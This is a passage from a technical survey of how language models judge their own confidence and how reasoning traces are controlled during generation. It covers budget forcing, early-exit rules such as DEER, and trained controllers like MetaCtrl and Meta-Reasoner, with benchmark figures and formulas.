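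The same data show why the correction for task performance matters. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging positive and negative sentences than Mistral had when judging speech and writing, but its ratio was lower. DeepSeek's task was much easier, which raised its AUROC even though DeepSeek used less of the information it had.

The rating scale also affects the result. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) collected confidence ratings from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model used only three numbers for at least 78% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those were right. Average AUROC still ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, because a few distinct values can be enough to rank answers roughly.

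A scale from 0 to 20 worked better for every model. GPT-5.2's efficiency ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 60 to 100 worked worse, because the models kept using numbers near the top. However, Dai and Wang calculated d′ from the confidence ratings themselves, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply to their ratios. Meta-d′ on its own also rose with the 0 to 20 scale, from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2. The 0 to 20 scale is probably better, but how much better is uncertain.

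Confidence can also be measured without asking the model. Cacioli used the average log-probability that a model assigned to the tokens of its answer. In four small open models, this measure removed 15% to 30% of the uncertainty about which trivia answers were right, which is enough to be useful. When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3-8B rose from 47.8% to 74.0%. Gemma-2-9B, whose confidence was the least informative, rose from 62.7% to 80.1%. In all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions.

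Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that less accurate models monitored themselves better. Cacioli withdrew that claim in July 2026 after finding that the scoring program had rejected many correct answers because they were wordy. For one model, it rejected 53% of the answers that people judged correct. Liu and colleagues' survey relies on an earlier version, including its finding that AUROC and the efficiency ratio rank the models in opposite orders. With the corrected scores and the new measure of efficiency, the two rankings are identical.

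### Information a model has and information it uses

A model's internal activity can contain information about correctness that never affects its answer. Researchers look for this information with probes, such as the one that predicted success from the first few tokens of reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe others that use the model's representation of the last token, its attention scores or its output probabilities to tell right answers from wrong ones. According to the survey, models often fail to adapt their behavior even when such information is present. In one case a probe improved decisions about when to use a tool, but a separate program, not the model, acted on the signal.

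When Eisenstadt and colleagues altered the progress signal, the length of the reasoning changed, so the model was apparently using the signal to control how long it reasoned. As with the planned words in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, changing the signal gives better evidence that the model uses it than reading it does.

Models use some of the information they have when they make decisions. Servajean and Servajean told models that one of two answers was risky, and in most cases the models gave it less often. Their sensitivity showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons. Switching answers at random would have lowered it, so the models probably switched mostly on the doubtful cases. In the job experiment, too, the models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. Their bad decisions came mainly from estimates that were too high, which a better decision rule would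 not have corrected.

### Self-monitoring or its imitation

Models learn from text in which people say they are 90% sure or stop to check a sum, so they could reproduce that language without monitoring anything. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the view that apparent self-awareness is sophisticated pattern recognition.

Studies of rating scales give some reason to doubt models' judgments of their own reasoning. When Dai and Wang asked models for a number from 3 to 38, every model still gave multiples of five more than half the time, and 18% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were clearly outside the range. Liu and colleagues also cite debates in which both sides were highly confident of winning, and evidence that reflective passages in a reasoning trace often barely change a model's confidence. One study in their survey found that long reasoning made models more accurate but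 worse at assessing themselves, although it tested only tasks that involved manipulating digits.

The case for real monitoring depends on experiments that control what happens inside the model. In some, researchers insert a pattern of activity that represents a concept and ask the model whether it notices anything. Models sometimes identify the concept correctly, which they could not do just by repeating what people usually say about themselves. However, the inserted concept might also make related words more likely, and Liu and colleagues describe the ability as fragile. In other experiments, a model sees examples labeled with measurements of its own internal activity, then has to report or change that activity. Models with 8 to 70 billion parameters often did this better than chance, but only for a small part of their internal activity. Experiments on models' knowledge of grammar found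 no introspection.

Much of the disagreement is about what introspection requires. Liu and colleagues' definition requires a model to draw on internal states that an outside observer can't see. Good discrimination alone doesn't meet that standard, because an observer can also guess that a model will get a hard question wrong. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were outside observers, since a fresh copy of a model has no access to the first copy's internal activity.

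Servajean and Servajean leave open what a model's confidence is based on, and argue that in practice it only needs to predict correctness. This is reasonable for choosing a method in advance, when only the question is available. The basis for confidence matters more during a task, because confidence based only on the question's difficulty can't reveal an error in a particular attempt.

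## Changing a chain of thought while it is being written

Models often misjudge their own work during a task, but a controller can change a trace without relying on the model's self-assessment. The simplest controllers follow a fixed rule with a trigger and an action. The trigger might be a token count, a word such as "wait", or a confidence score above a threshold. The action might end the reasoning, extend it, add a sentence, block a word, or let another model choose the next token. These controllers do not require retraining the model, but they need access to the trace as the model writes it.

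### Overthinking and underthinking

Researchers mostly use fixed rules to correct overthinking (reasoning for longer than is useful) or underthinking (stopping too soon). They cannot directly observe how much more reasoning would help, so they look for signs of either problem in the trace.

The usual sign of overthinking is that a model re-solves a problem it has already answered. An early study, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), found that QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 typically wrote two to four solutions per problem, and one response contained 13. Both models tended to write more solutions on the easier test sets.

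Researchers use "underthinking" to mean either too little reasoning for a hard problem or dropping a promising approach too soon, often with the word "alternatively". The second sense comes from *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) and can apply even to a very long trace. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), wrong answers on hard benchmarks contained 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more changes of approach. This doesn't prove that the switching caused the errors, because harder problems probably produce more switching and more errors.

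*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim et al., 2025) measures overthinking and the first kind of underthinking together. On simple questions, a model's score is the share it answers correctly with fewer than t thinking tokens, averaged over every t up to 1,000. A model that is always right after exactly 400 tokens scores 0.6. On hard questions, the score is ordinary accuracy. Most of the reasoning models tested wrote more than 1,300 tokens on simple questions, such as how many centimeters long a one-meter steel rod is. Qwen3-8B answered 98.1% of the simple questions correctly, but its length-adjusted score was only 0.163. With its thinking stage off, it scored 0.958 on the simple questions, but its accuracy on the hard ones fell from 47.7% to 14.0%.

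### Forcing a length

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*. Reasoning models write a special marker when they finish thinking, and budget forcing controls when that marker appears. If the reasoning reaches a maximum length, budget forcing inserts the marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers from the reasoning it has written so far. To lengthen the reasoning, budget forcing blocks the marker when the model is about to write it and adds "Wait" instead.

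In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to finish. After the program added "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and found three. The program had no information that the first count was wrong and would have added the same word after a correct count, so this is control without monitoring.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested the method on s1-32B, a model they had trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. Extending its reasoning raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57% (15 to 17 problems). The improvement leveled off when they blocked the marker up to six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

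They also compared "Wait" with other strings, blocking the marker twice each time. The model solved 16 AIME problems with "Wait" and 15 with each of "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no added word. A difference of one problem is weak evidence that the choice of word matters. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy was 93.0% with "Wait" and 90.2% with no added word, so adding a word seemed to help when the marker was blocked. But accuracy was also 93.0% when the model stopped by itself, so the extra reasoning did not improve it.

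Budget forcing limits length more reliably than a request in the prompt. It kept every test run within the intended limit, while stating a token limit in the prompt did so in 40% of runs. This fits the finding that DeepSeek-R1 often exceeds a budget stated in the prompt.

A variant in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) adds "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact length, from 256 to 16,384 tokens, to compare accuracy at each length. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes overthinking as a curve of accuracy against trace length that first rises and then falls.

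Such curves need careful interpretation because the length of a trace also depends on how the attempt is going. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled traces from s1-32B until one happened to fit under a given length limit. Accuracy was higher with tighter limits, probably because short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start. Cutting a bad attempt short would not put it on the right track.

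### Stopping when an answer is ready

A rule can also use the trace to determine when to stop the reasoning. Stopping early is often useful because models tend to reach their final answer well before they finish writing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found this with probes. In one of its examples, a model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, although its internal activity already showed high confidence in its answer.

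In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) cut off reasoning traces on AIME 2024 at different places to find where a model could stop early and still answer correctly. The model answered correctly from at least one cutoff on about 75% of problems, and from a cutoff in the first half of the trace on 36.7%. Identifying these cutoffs requires knowing the right answer, so they built a rule called DEER that uses the model's confidence instead.

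DEER's trigger is a word such as "Wait", which often marks the end of one stretch of reasoning. At that point, the program makes the model write a trial answer and calculates its confidence:

C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

where pᵢ is the probability of the most likely token at position i of the trial answer. If C is above a threshold, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker. Otherwise it deletes the trial answer and lets the reasoning continue. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80 has a confidence of 0.92, so with a threshold of 0.95 the model would keep reasoning.

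On four benchmarks, DEER shortened the traces of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models by about 30% to 43% and raised their average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the version published in 2026, Yang and colleagues extended the tests to 11 models and 10 benchmarks and reported average accuracy gains of 0.3 to 5.0 points. The early results may overstate the improvement, because the unmodified models did poorly. The largest scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 in these tests, but its developer reported 72.6%, according to Muennighoff and colleagues.

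Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, ran DEER on three Qwen3 models. It made traces 23% to 30% shorter but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points. They attribute the loss to overconfidence, since a wrong trial answer can also have a high probability. In their own method, the model rereads the question and the trace at each such word and rates from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. The program stops the reasoning only at a rating of 100. This made traces 29% to 35% shorter and changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction.

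A shorter trace can still take longer to produce. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, DEER reduced the average length from 4,480 to 2,601 tokens but raised the waiting time from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, because the model also had to write the trial answers. They suggest writing the trial answers in parallel with the reasoning to avoid the delay. Self-rating reduced the time to 1.9 seconds.

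Another approach is to stop the reasoning when the model's answer is stable, rather than when its confidence is high. Dynasor-CoT, introduced by Fu and colleagues, prompts the model for a trial answer at fixed intervals and stops when consecutive answers agree. The model therefore has to continue past its first correct answer to confirm it, and the method will also stop a model that repeats the same wrong answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that trial answers are impractical when the output is long or open-ended, which makes both confidence and stability hard to use for such outputs.

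All of these methods assume that the model stops reasoning when the end-of-thinking marker appears, but often it doesn't. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes keep reasoning in the answer and then write a second marker. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Responses with a second marker | DEER | Dynasor-CoT |
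|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

Koh and colleagues examined R1-Distill-14B with DEER on MATH-500. They found no second marker in responses where the model had ended its own reasoning, but one appeared in about 40% of responses where DEER had removed more than 90% of the trace. The text before the second marker contained words such as "Wait" and tended to be longer when DEER had cut more.

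Koh and colleagues suspected that the inserted marker had too little influence on what followed. They increased the model's attention to the marker, which is the weight the model gives it when computing later tokens. This made the unwanted reasoning much rarer and the answers shorter. But among the 99 MATH-500 responses that had continued reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so some of the extra reasoning had been useful. Gains on the other 401 problems made up for the loss. The accuracy of an early-stopping method may therefore depend partly on reasoning it failed to stop.

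### Adding a sentence to the trace

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes Thinking Intervention, a method that changes the content of the reasoning. A program checks the end of the trace for a trigger string and adds a prepared sentence when it finds one. The string can be the marker that opens or closes the reasoning, or a word such as "wait".

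If a user asks for an itinerary without commas, Thinking Intervention starts the model's reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas", and the model continues from there. An ordinary reminder would instead repeat the constraint in the prompt.

The main test of instruction following used IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with constraints that a program can check. A response counts as correct only if it meets every constraint in its prompt. The added sentence raised accuracy by 5.7, 5.0 and 6.7 points for distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and by 3.0 points for QwQ-32B. For the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it beat a reminder in the prompt by only 1.9 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from repeating the constraint, and less from putting it in the trace. The added sentence and the prompt reminder also work together, and QwQ-32B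 reached 82.4% with both.

The paper's explanation for the advantage of the trace is also about attention. While a model reasons, it gives most of its attention to earlier parts of the reasoning and little to the prompt, so a reminder in the prompt has less influence than the same words in the trace. This is plausible, but the evidence is attention maps, which show where attention goes without proving that it causes the improvement. Koh and colleagues' experiment gives the explanation some support, because changing the attention to an inserted token changed what the model wrote. The experiment also suggests that a model won't necessarily use text placed in the trace.

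On a test of refusing harmful requests, "you should" worked about as well as "I should". This is some evidence against another possible explanation, that the sentence works because it sounds like the model's own resolution. Position mattered more than the pronoun on that test, and sentences in the middle or near the end of the reasoning had less effect than those at the start, perhaps because a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect as it develops.

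Adding the sentence at the start is barely in-task control, because the program chooses it from the question before the model has written any reasoning. Its policy is π(a | x), as it is for a plan in the prompt. The IFEval results therefore show that the location of an instruction matters, but they give no evidence that reading the trace helped.

### Blocking words

Some rules prevent the model from writing words that usually introduce more reasoning. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, examined 6,023 responses from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The responses averaged 106 "thinking tokens", such as "wait", "hmm" and "however", and "wait" made up 37% of them. Wrong responses had twice as many thinking tokens as right ones.

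One "wait" also makes others more likely. When Ding and colleagues inserted the word into 100 responses that had none, the probability of another "wait" in the next 20 positions rose a hundredfold. That probability was presumably very low to begin with, but the result suggests how one doubt can lead to a series of checks.

They then penalized eight words and phrases, including "wait", "alternatively", "maybe" and "but", each time the model chose a token. The model used about 1,000 fewer tokens per response on MATH-500, with little change in accuracy at any difficulty level. Failures due to excessive reflection or running out of space fell from 86% to 37%.

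This may be compatible with budget forcing, which improved accuracy by adding "Wait", because a small model that keeps repeating its checks has more to gain from fewer of them than a model that is about to submit a wrong answer. Blocking also did less well on larger models. When Xiang and colleagues tested a similar method, NoWait, on Qwen3 models, average accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The smallest of them, Qwen3-8B, lost 1.1 points on grade-school math and 4.5 points on graduate-level science questions.

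### Letting a stronger model choose a few tokens

A controller can also correct individual tokens. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a base model, which has no reasoning training, write most of a solution while a larger reasoning model occasionally chose a token. The main experiment paired the 0.6-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning version.

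At every step, both models compute a probability for each possible next token y. The disagreement between them is

s_t = −Σ_y p_b(y) · log p_r(y)

where p_b is the base model's probability and p_r is the reasoning model's. The score is high when the base model favors tokens that the reasoning model considers unlikely. If the base model is certain of a token to which the reasoning model gives a 90% probability, the score is about 0.11. If the reasoning model gives it 1%, the score is 4.6.

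The reasoning model takes over when the score passes both parts of a gate:

s_t > τ and s_t > λ · (average score over the previous 64 tokens)

Shen and colleagues set the threshold τ on 500 practice problems so that only the highest 3% or 5% of scores exceeded it. The factor λ is the average of those high scores divided by the average of all scores. The second condition prevents repeated takeovers in a passage where disagreement is high throughout. Each takeover lasts one token, and then the base model continues.

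The budget is the share of tokens that the reasoning model writes. The table gives averages over six math benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem.

| Method | Tokens from the 8B model | Accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base model alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Takeovers at random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| 8B model writes the opening | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
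| Disagreement gate, small budget | 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Disagreement gate, larger budget | 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| 0.6B reasoning model alone | 0% | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| 8B reasoning model alone | 100% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Shen and colleagues report that the two budgets recovered 91% and 157% of the gap between the base model and the *small* reasoning model in problems solved at least once. In ordinary accuracy, the figures are 53% and 130%. The takeovers recovered about 25% and 61% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the 8B model, which supplied the tokens. This is still a large effect for so few tokens. With the larger budget, 152 of 400 problems went from never solved to solved at least once, and only three went the other way.

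The method doesn't save much computation in this form, because the 8B model has to evaluate every token to measure disagreement. A gate that needs less computation uses only the base model's uncertainty about its next token. With 8% of tokens from the 8B model, this gate reached 65.8% accuracy, higher than the disagreement gate reached with 13%. So the base model's uncertainty was a good indicator of where to use the 8B model's tokens, even though the base model couldn't supply the right tokens itself.

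Shen and colleagues classified the tokens the reasoning model wrote as planning or execution. Planning tokens were 1.9% of the classifiable tokens in the base model's output but 33.3% of the classifiable takeovers. They concluded that the base model mostly fails at planning but can carry out the routine steps.

The categories are rough, however. A token counts as planning if it appears on a list that includes "plan" and "strategy" but also "wait", "so", "let" and "how". Execution tokens are numbers, operators and other mathematical symbols, and the analysis leaves out everything else. Reasoning models use words such as "wait" very often, so part of the increase may reflect their style. A comparison within the base model's own output partly avoids this problem. In that comparison, planning tokens made up 14.1% of the 1% of tokens with the most disagreement, about 7.5 times their usual share.

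One example of a takeover involves a problem about a soccer match. An awkward sentence in the problem gives team A's second-half goals as a quarter of team B's, and team B's as four times its own first-half total. The base model misread this, gave several different totals and began to repeat itself. In the corrected trace, the reasoning model supplied a few words, such as "But" and "Let", that led to a recheck of the sentence. The base model wrote most of that check and reached the correct total, 16.

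These words serve more to monitor the work than to plan it, although they are listed as planning words. The two are hard to separate in a trace, because "let me double-check" both expresses a doubt and states what to do next. Models also make such decisions after the beginning of a trace. The strongest disagreements were concentrated in the first fifth of the output, but having the 8B model write the opening worked less well than letting it correct 4% of tokens wherever the gate opened. A plan inside a trace therefore seems to consist partly of small choices that the model makes as it works.

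### One rule for easy and hard problems

A rule that works on one set of problems can do harm on another. Xiang and colleagues' results with Qwen3-8B show this clearly because the model was the same throughout. The problems in OlympiadBench are much harder than those in GSM8K.

| Rule | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | OlympiadBench accuracy | OlympiadBench tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 96.0% | 2,208 | 66.4% | 9,182 |
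| Skip the reasoning | 92.6% | 303 | 48.3% | 2,385 |
| Block "wait" and similar words | 94.9% | 1,307 | 62.4% | 6,998 |
| Stop at a confident trial answer | 95.1% | 963 | 63.4% | 5,768 |
| Stop when the model rates its reasoning sufficient | 95.1% | 1,152 | 66.4% | 6,180 |

Skipping the reasoning removes most of the overthinking on GSM8K. It saves 86% of the tokens and lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, which many users would accept. On OlympiadBench, skipping the reasoning lowers accuracy by 18.1 points because the model then underthinks. Self-rating does best on the harder problems because it lets the model continue when the trace looks incomplete.

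Always lengthening the trace can waste tokens. Adding "Wait" twice to every trace helped s1-32B solve one more AIME problem, but on MATH-500 it added tokens without improving accuracy. Even a rule that does well on both kinds of problem needs a threshold, and the best threshold can differ between the two.

Training a model to reason more briefly can also lower its accuracy on hard tasks, as it did in five of the six combinations of model and training method that Aggarwal and colleagues tested. L1, which trains a model to keep to a length limit, cut Qwen3-8B's thinking on simple questions by 45% while lowering its accuracy on them by only 0.6 points, but its accuracy on hard tasks fell from 47.7% to 34.6%. The exception was AdaptThink, another method that rewards brevity as well as correct answers. It cut a smaller model's thinking by 82% on simple questions but by only 13% on hard tasks,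 where accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

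## Controllers trained to steer reasoning

A fixed rule applies the same trigger to every trace, although the best moment to intervene varies with the problem and the model. Researchers have tried three more flexible approaches. The first adds a separate controller that reads the trace of an unmodified reasoning model and intervenes between paragraphs. The second uses an orchestrating model to divide up the problem and choose what kind of thinking each part needs. The third trains the reasoning model to regulate its own work.

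### MetaCtrl: a controller that sets the pace

MetaCtrl (September 2026) pairs a reasoning model with a 4-billion-parameter controller. During training, Wen and colleagues used a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model as the reasoner. The reasoner writes its first passage without interference. After that, it pauses whenever a paragraph ends with a full stop or a question mark, and the controller chooses one of four actions.

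| Action | Text added to the trace |
|---|---|
| Continue | None |
| Fast-think | A request to keep only the essential steps and avoid repetition |
| Skip-think | A request to go to the answer with as little reasoning as possible |
| Stop-think | A statement that the reasoning is sufficient, with an instruction to conclude |

The added text never mentions the content of the problem, so the controller can change the pace of the reasoning but can't contribute to the solution. Even stop-think leaves the existing trace intact and lets the reasoner write a short conclusion.

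One test problem is to find z + 1/z + z² + 1/z² for a complex number z with z⁵ = 1 and z ≠ 1. Since z⁵ = 1, 1/z equals z⁴ and 1/z² equals z³, so the expression is z + z² + z³ + z⁴. The numbers 1, z, z², z³ and z⁴ add up to zero, so the answer is −1. Without a controller, the reasoner found this answer and then confirmed it by several other methods, using 7,043 tokens, compared with 957 with MetaCtrl. The controller chose fast-think once near the beginning, let the derivation continue, and chose stop-think when the reasoner reached −1.

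Wen and colleagues trained the controller on 7,500 math problems without showing it any examples of good interventions. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The system attempts each problem eight times, and training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The reward for attempt i is

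R_i = 1 + 0.5 · e_i if the answer is correct, and R_i = −1 if it is wrong

e_i = (L_max − L_i) / (L_max − L_min)

Here L_i is the number of tokens the reasoner wrote, and L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct traces for the same problem. Suppose three correct traces have 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. Their relative efficiencies e are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their rewards are 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A fourth trace that stops after 500 tokens with a wrong answer gets −1, because only correct traces receive the brevity bonus.

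GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. The average for these four attempts is 0.69, so the adjusted rewards are about +0.81, +0.56, +0.31 and −1.69. Training therefore encourages even the 6,000-token trace. If the group had contained only the three correct traces, the average would have been 1.25 and the longest trace would have received an adjusted reward of −0.25. The pressure to be brief is therefore strongest on problems that the reasoner solves every time.

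### How much accuracy the reward will trade for brevity

Limiting the bonus to correct traces doesn't make brevity free of risk. Suppose the controller can let a trace run to the longest length, where the answer is certain to be right, or cut it to the shortest length, where the answer is right with probability p. The long trace earns 1, and the short one earns 1.5p − (1 − p) on average. Cutting pays if p is above 0.8, so the controller could gain by giving up as many as a fifth of its correct answers. In general, with reward r for a correct answer, w for a wrong one and λ for the brevity bonus, cutting pays if

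p > (r − w) / (r − w + λ)

Wen and colleagues tested five settings of these rewards. The table puts them in order of the break-even value of p.

| r, w, λ | Break-even p | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | OlympiadBench accuracy | OlympiadBench tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1 | 0.67 | 82.0% | 1,284 | 40.9% | 1,968 |
| 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 85.8% | 1,553 | 45.9% | 2,590 |
| 1, −1, 0.5 (default) | 0.80 | 88.0% | 1,644 | 52.3% | 2,965 |
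| 1.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.83 | 88.8% | 1,739 | 52.3% | 3,092 |
| 2, −1, 0.5 | 0.86 | 90.8% | 1,921 | 53.3% | 3,870 |
| No controller | – | 85.2% | 2,857 | 48.6% | 8,347 |

Trace length follows the break-even value exactly, including on the other three benchmarks in the comparison. Doubling the brevity bonus made the reasoner less accurate with the controller than without it.

Wen and colleagues preferred the default because it was the only setting that beat the uncontrolled reasoner on all five benchmarks. This distinction depends on AIME 2024, where the default scored 56.7% and the other settings between 30.7% and 44.0%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so some of this lead is probably luck.

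### Learning to leave the reasoner alone

Training mostly taught the controller to intervene less. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, the untrained controller chose fast-think at 86.9% of pauses and continue at 0.6%. After training, it chose continue at 77.2%. The trained controller chose stop-think three times as often on easy problems as on hard ones. During training, the average trace grew from about 1,100 to 1,550 tokens, and accuracy on the validation problems rose from about 79% to 87%.

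Large general-purpose models did worse as controllers. Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Luna, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and two Qwen-3.8 models without training them for the role. On MATH-500, none of them reached the 85.2% that the reasoner scored alone, and several often hurried it through difficult problems. A controller has to estimate how much work a particular kind of reasoner has left, and skill at mathematics doesn't automatically provide that ability.

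The timing of the pauses matters too. When the controller acted at words such as "wait" instead of at paragraph ends, traces became 65% shorter on MATH-500, but accuracy fell to 71.2%. Acting every 300 tokens made the traces 27% longer than with no controller. Wen and colleagues also tried a fifth action, which asked the reasoner to check its work, but it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 70.8% on AMC, another set of competition problems, and lengthened the traces.

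### Controllers that give advice

*Meta-Reasoner* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the controller a wider range of actions. After each round, the reasoner summarizes its progress in a short report, which the controller uses to pick a strategy. One strategy is to backtrack to a mistake in an earlier step. Another, used when the reasoning has become circular, is to return to the last successful point and try a different path. Other strategies include restarting, splitting the task into parts and resolving conflicting results.

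A contextual bandit algorithm called LinUCB makes the choice. It turns the report into a list of numbers v and scores each strategy a:

score(a) = θ_a · v + α · u_a(v)

The weights θ_a predict how well the strategy will work, based on earlier results. The term u_a(v) is large when the algorithm has seldom tried the strategy in similar situations, and α sets how much this uncertainty counts. If α is 1, a restart with a predicted reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.3 beats backtracking with a predicted reward of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1. A more advanced version lets a language model add new strategies to the list as it works.

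In the first version of *Meta-Reasoner* (2025), GPT-4o-mini solved 89% of Game of 24 puzzles with the paper's method, compared with 4% with chain of thought and 74% with the better of two Tree of Thoughts settings. In the published version, Sui and colleagues report that the method is 9% to 12% more accurate than earlier methods and takes 28% to 35% less time with the same computation.

The bandit ignores how one choice affects the next, so it can undervalue a restart, which throws away progress and may make the next report look worse even when restarting was right. A language model evaluates the progress to produce the reward, so the bandit can also learn from mistaken evaluations. The summaries save computation but leave out details that a controller might need. A controller that reads only that the model "reached 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8" cannot tell that the model computed 4 × 8 − 8 and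 left the 7 unused.

*Meta-R1* also adds a second model, but prompts it instead of training it. Before the task, this model lists what the problem gives, what it asks for and what constraints apply. It then rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, which determines the reasoning strategy and the maximum number of steps. While the reasoner works, a program counts certain words in each chunk of text:

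ρ = (marker words in the chunk) / (all tokens in the chunk)

Words such as "let" and "assume" can signal a factual error, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" can signal a problem with the approach. The counts of these words only determine when the second model should read the chunk, and don't show that anything is wrong. The second model also reads the chunk if too many have gone by without a check. If it finds an error, it describes the error and suggests a correction. The program inserts this advice by forcing the reasoner to produce those exact tokens.

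Using a quick test to decide when to run a slower one is a sensible way to save computation. With a 14-billion-parameter reasoner, average accuracy on three math benchmarks rose from 84.0% to 85.7%, and the average trace fell from 5,691 to 3,831 tokens. The paper's abstract gives token use as 15.7% to 32.7% of the original, but 3,831 is 67% of 5,691, so those percentages seem to describe the reduction. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the second model's own mathematical ability, since its advice can include the correction. MetaCtrl rules out this explanation by using fixed sentences.

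### Orchestrators that choose the next kind of thinking

An orchestrator has more influence than a controller because it chooses the next piece of work. In Chain of Mindset, the supervising model writes an initial plan, calls one of four modes, takes in the result and revises the rest of the plan. Jiang and colleagues did not train any part of the system.

The spatial mode produces a diagram, and the convergent mode works through one question in depth. The divergent mode proposes two to five approaches and examines each in a separate model call, and the supervising model then chooses between them. The algorithmic mode writes and runs a program, and tries up to twice to repair it if it fails. Two further model calls, which Jiang and colleagues name the Context Gate, filter what passes between the supervising model and each mode. A mode receives only the relevant part of the history and returns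 only a short summary.

In one example, the question is how long the Sun's arms would be if the Sun were a head. The spatial mode draws a human figure and finds that an arm is about 3.5 times the size of a head. The supervising model detects that "size" could mean the Sun's radius or diameter and calls the convergent mode, which selects the radius. The algorithmic mode multiplies 696,340 km by 3.5 to get 2,437,190 km.

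This answer matches the one in the benchmark, but it is probably half what it should be, because the diagram measured the body in whole head-heights, which correspond to the Sun's diameter. The supervising model noticed the ambiguity but accepted a poor resolution of it. In a chain of specialized calls, each result depends on the ones before it, and the summaries make an earlier mistake harder to notice. The system still outperformed the strongest alternative method by almost 5 points overall with each of two base models.

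*Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes another untrained orchestrator, which chooses actions in its own words instead of from a list. It rates a problem from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and attention to detail, and follows the highest-rated ones. After each round, it estimates how much of each demand remains and calculates how much effort to spend next:

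E = 0.45 · (largest remaining demand) + 0.25 · (average demand) + 0.75 · u + 0.75 · r

where u is uncertainty and r is the risk of a contradiction or loop, both between 0 and 1. Suppose u is 0.2 and r is 0. Remaining demands of 4, 1 and 1 give an effort score of 2.45, while demands of 2, 2 and 2 give 1.55. One unsolved difficulty therefore keeps the effort high even when the rest of the problem is nearly finished.

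These estimates can be badly wrong. On a problem about swapping two pieces on a graph, Gemini 3.1 Pro settled on a standard algorithm for finding two separate paths, and the estimated remaining demand fell almost to zero. The system then checked unusual graphs and found some in which both pieces must use the same connection. Its uncertainty rose to 0.8, and it eventually found a correct method. A controller that stopped whenever remaining demand was low would have submitted the wrong algorithm.

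The demand estimates also contributed little to the results. Removing them and setting effort to the maximum lowered average accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.9 points across three models. About 96% of the problems given to Gemini 3.1 Pro ended after one round, so most of its improvement probably came from the initial guidance, which is closer to pre-task planning.

*Searching Meta Reasoning Skeleton to Guide LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and Yao, 2025) presents AutoMR, which replaces the orchestrating model with a small trained network. AutoMR represents reasoning as a graph in which each node is a step and each link shows how a new step uses an earlier one. There are seven types of link: next, reflect, explore, decompose, summarize, recall and answer. An eighth option, zero, means no link.

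The graph grows one node at a time. Before the language model writes a new step, the network chooses a link type for each earlier step. Step 6 might reflect on step 5 and summarize step 3 while ignoring the others. The chosen links determine the prompt for the new step. If the network chooses zero for every earlier step, the reasoning ends and the model answers. A solution with ten steps requires 55 of these choices, plus 11 to end it. Each choice takes very little computation because the network reuses internal activity that the language model has already produced.

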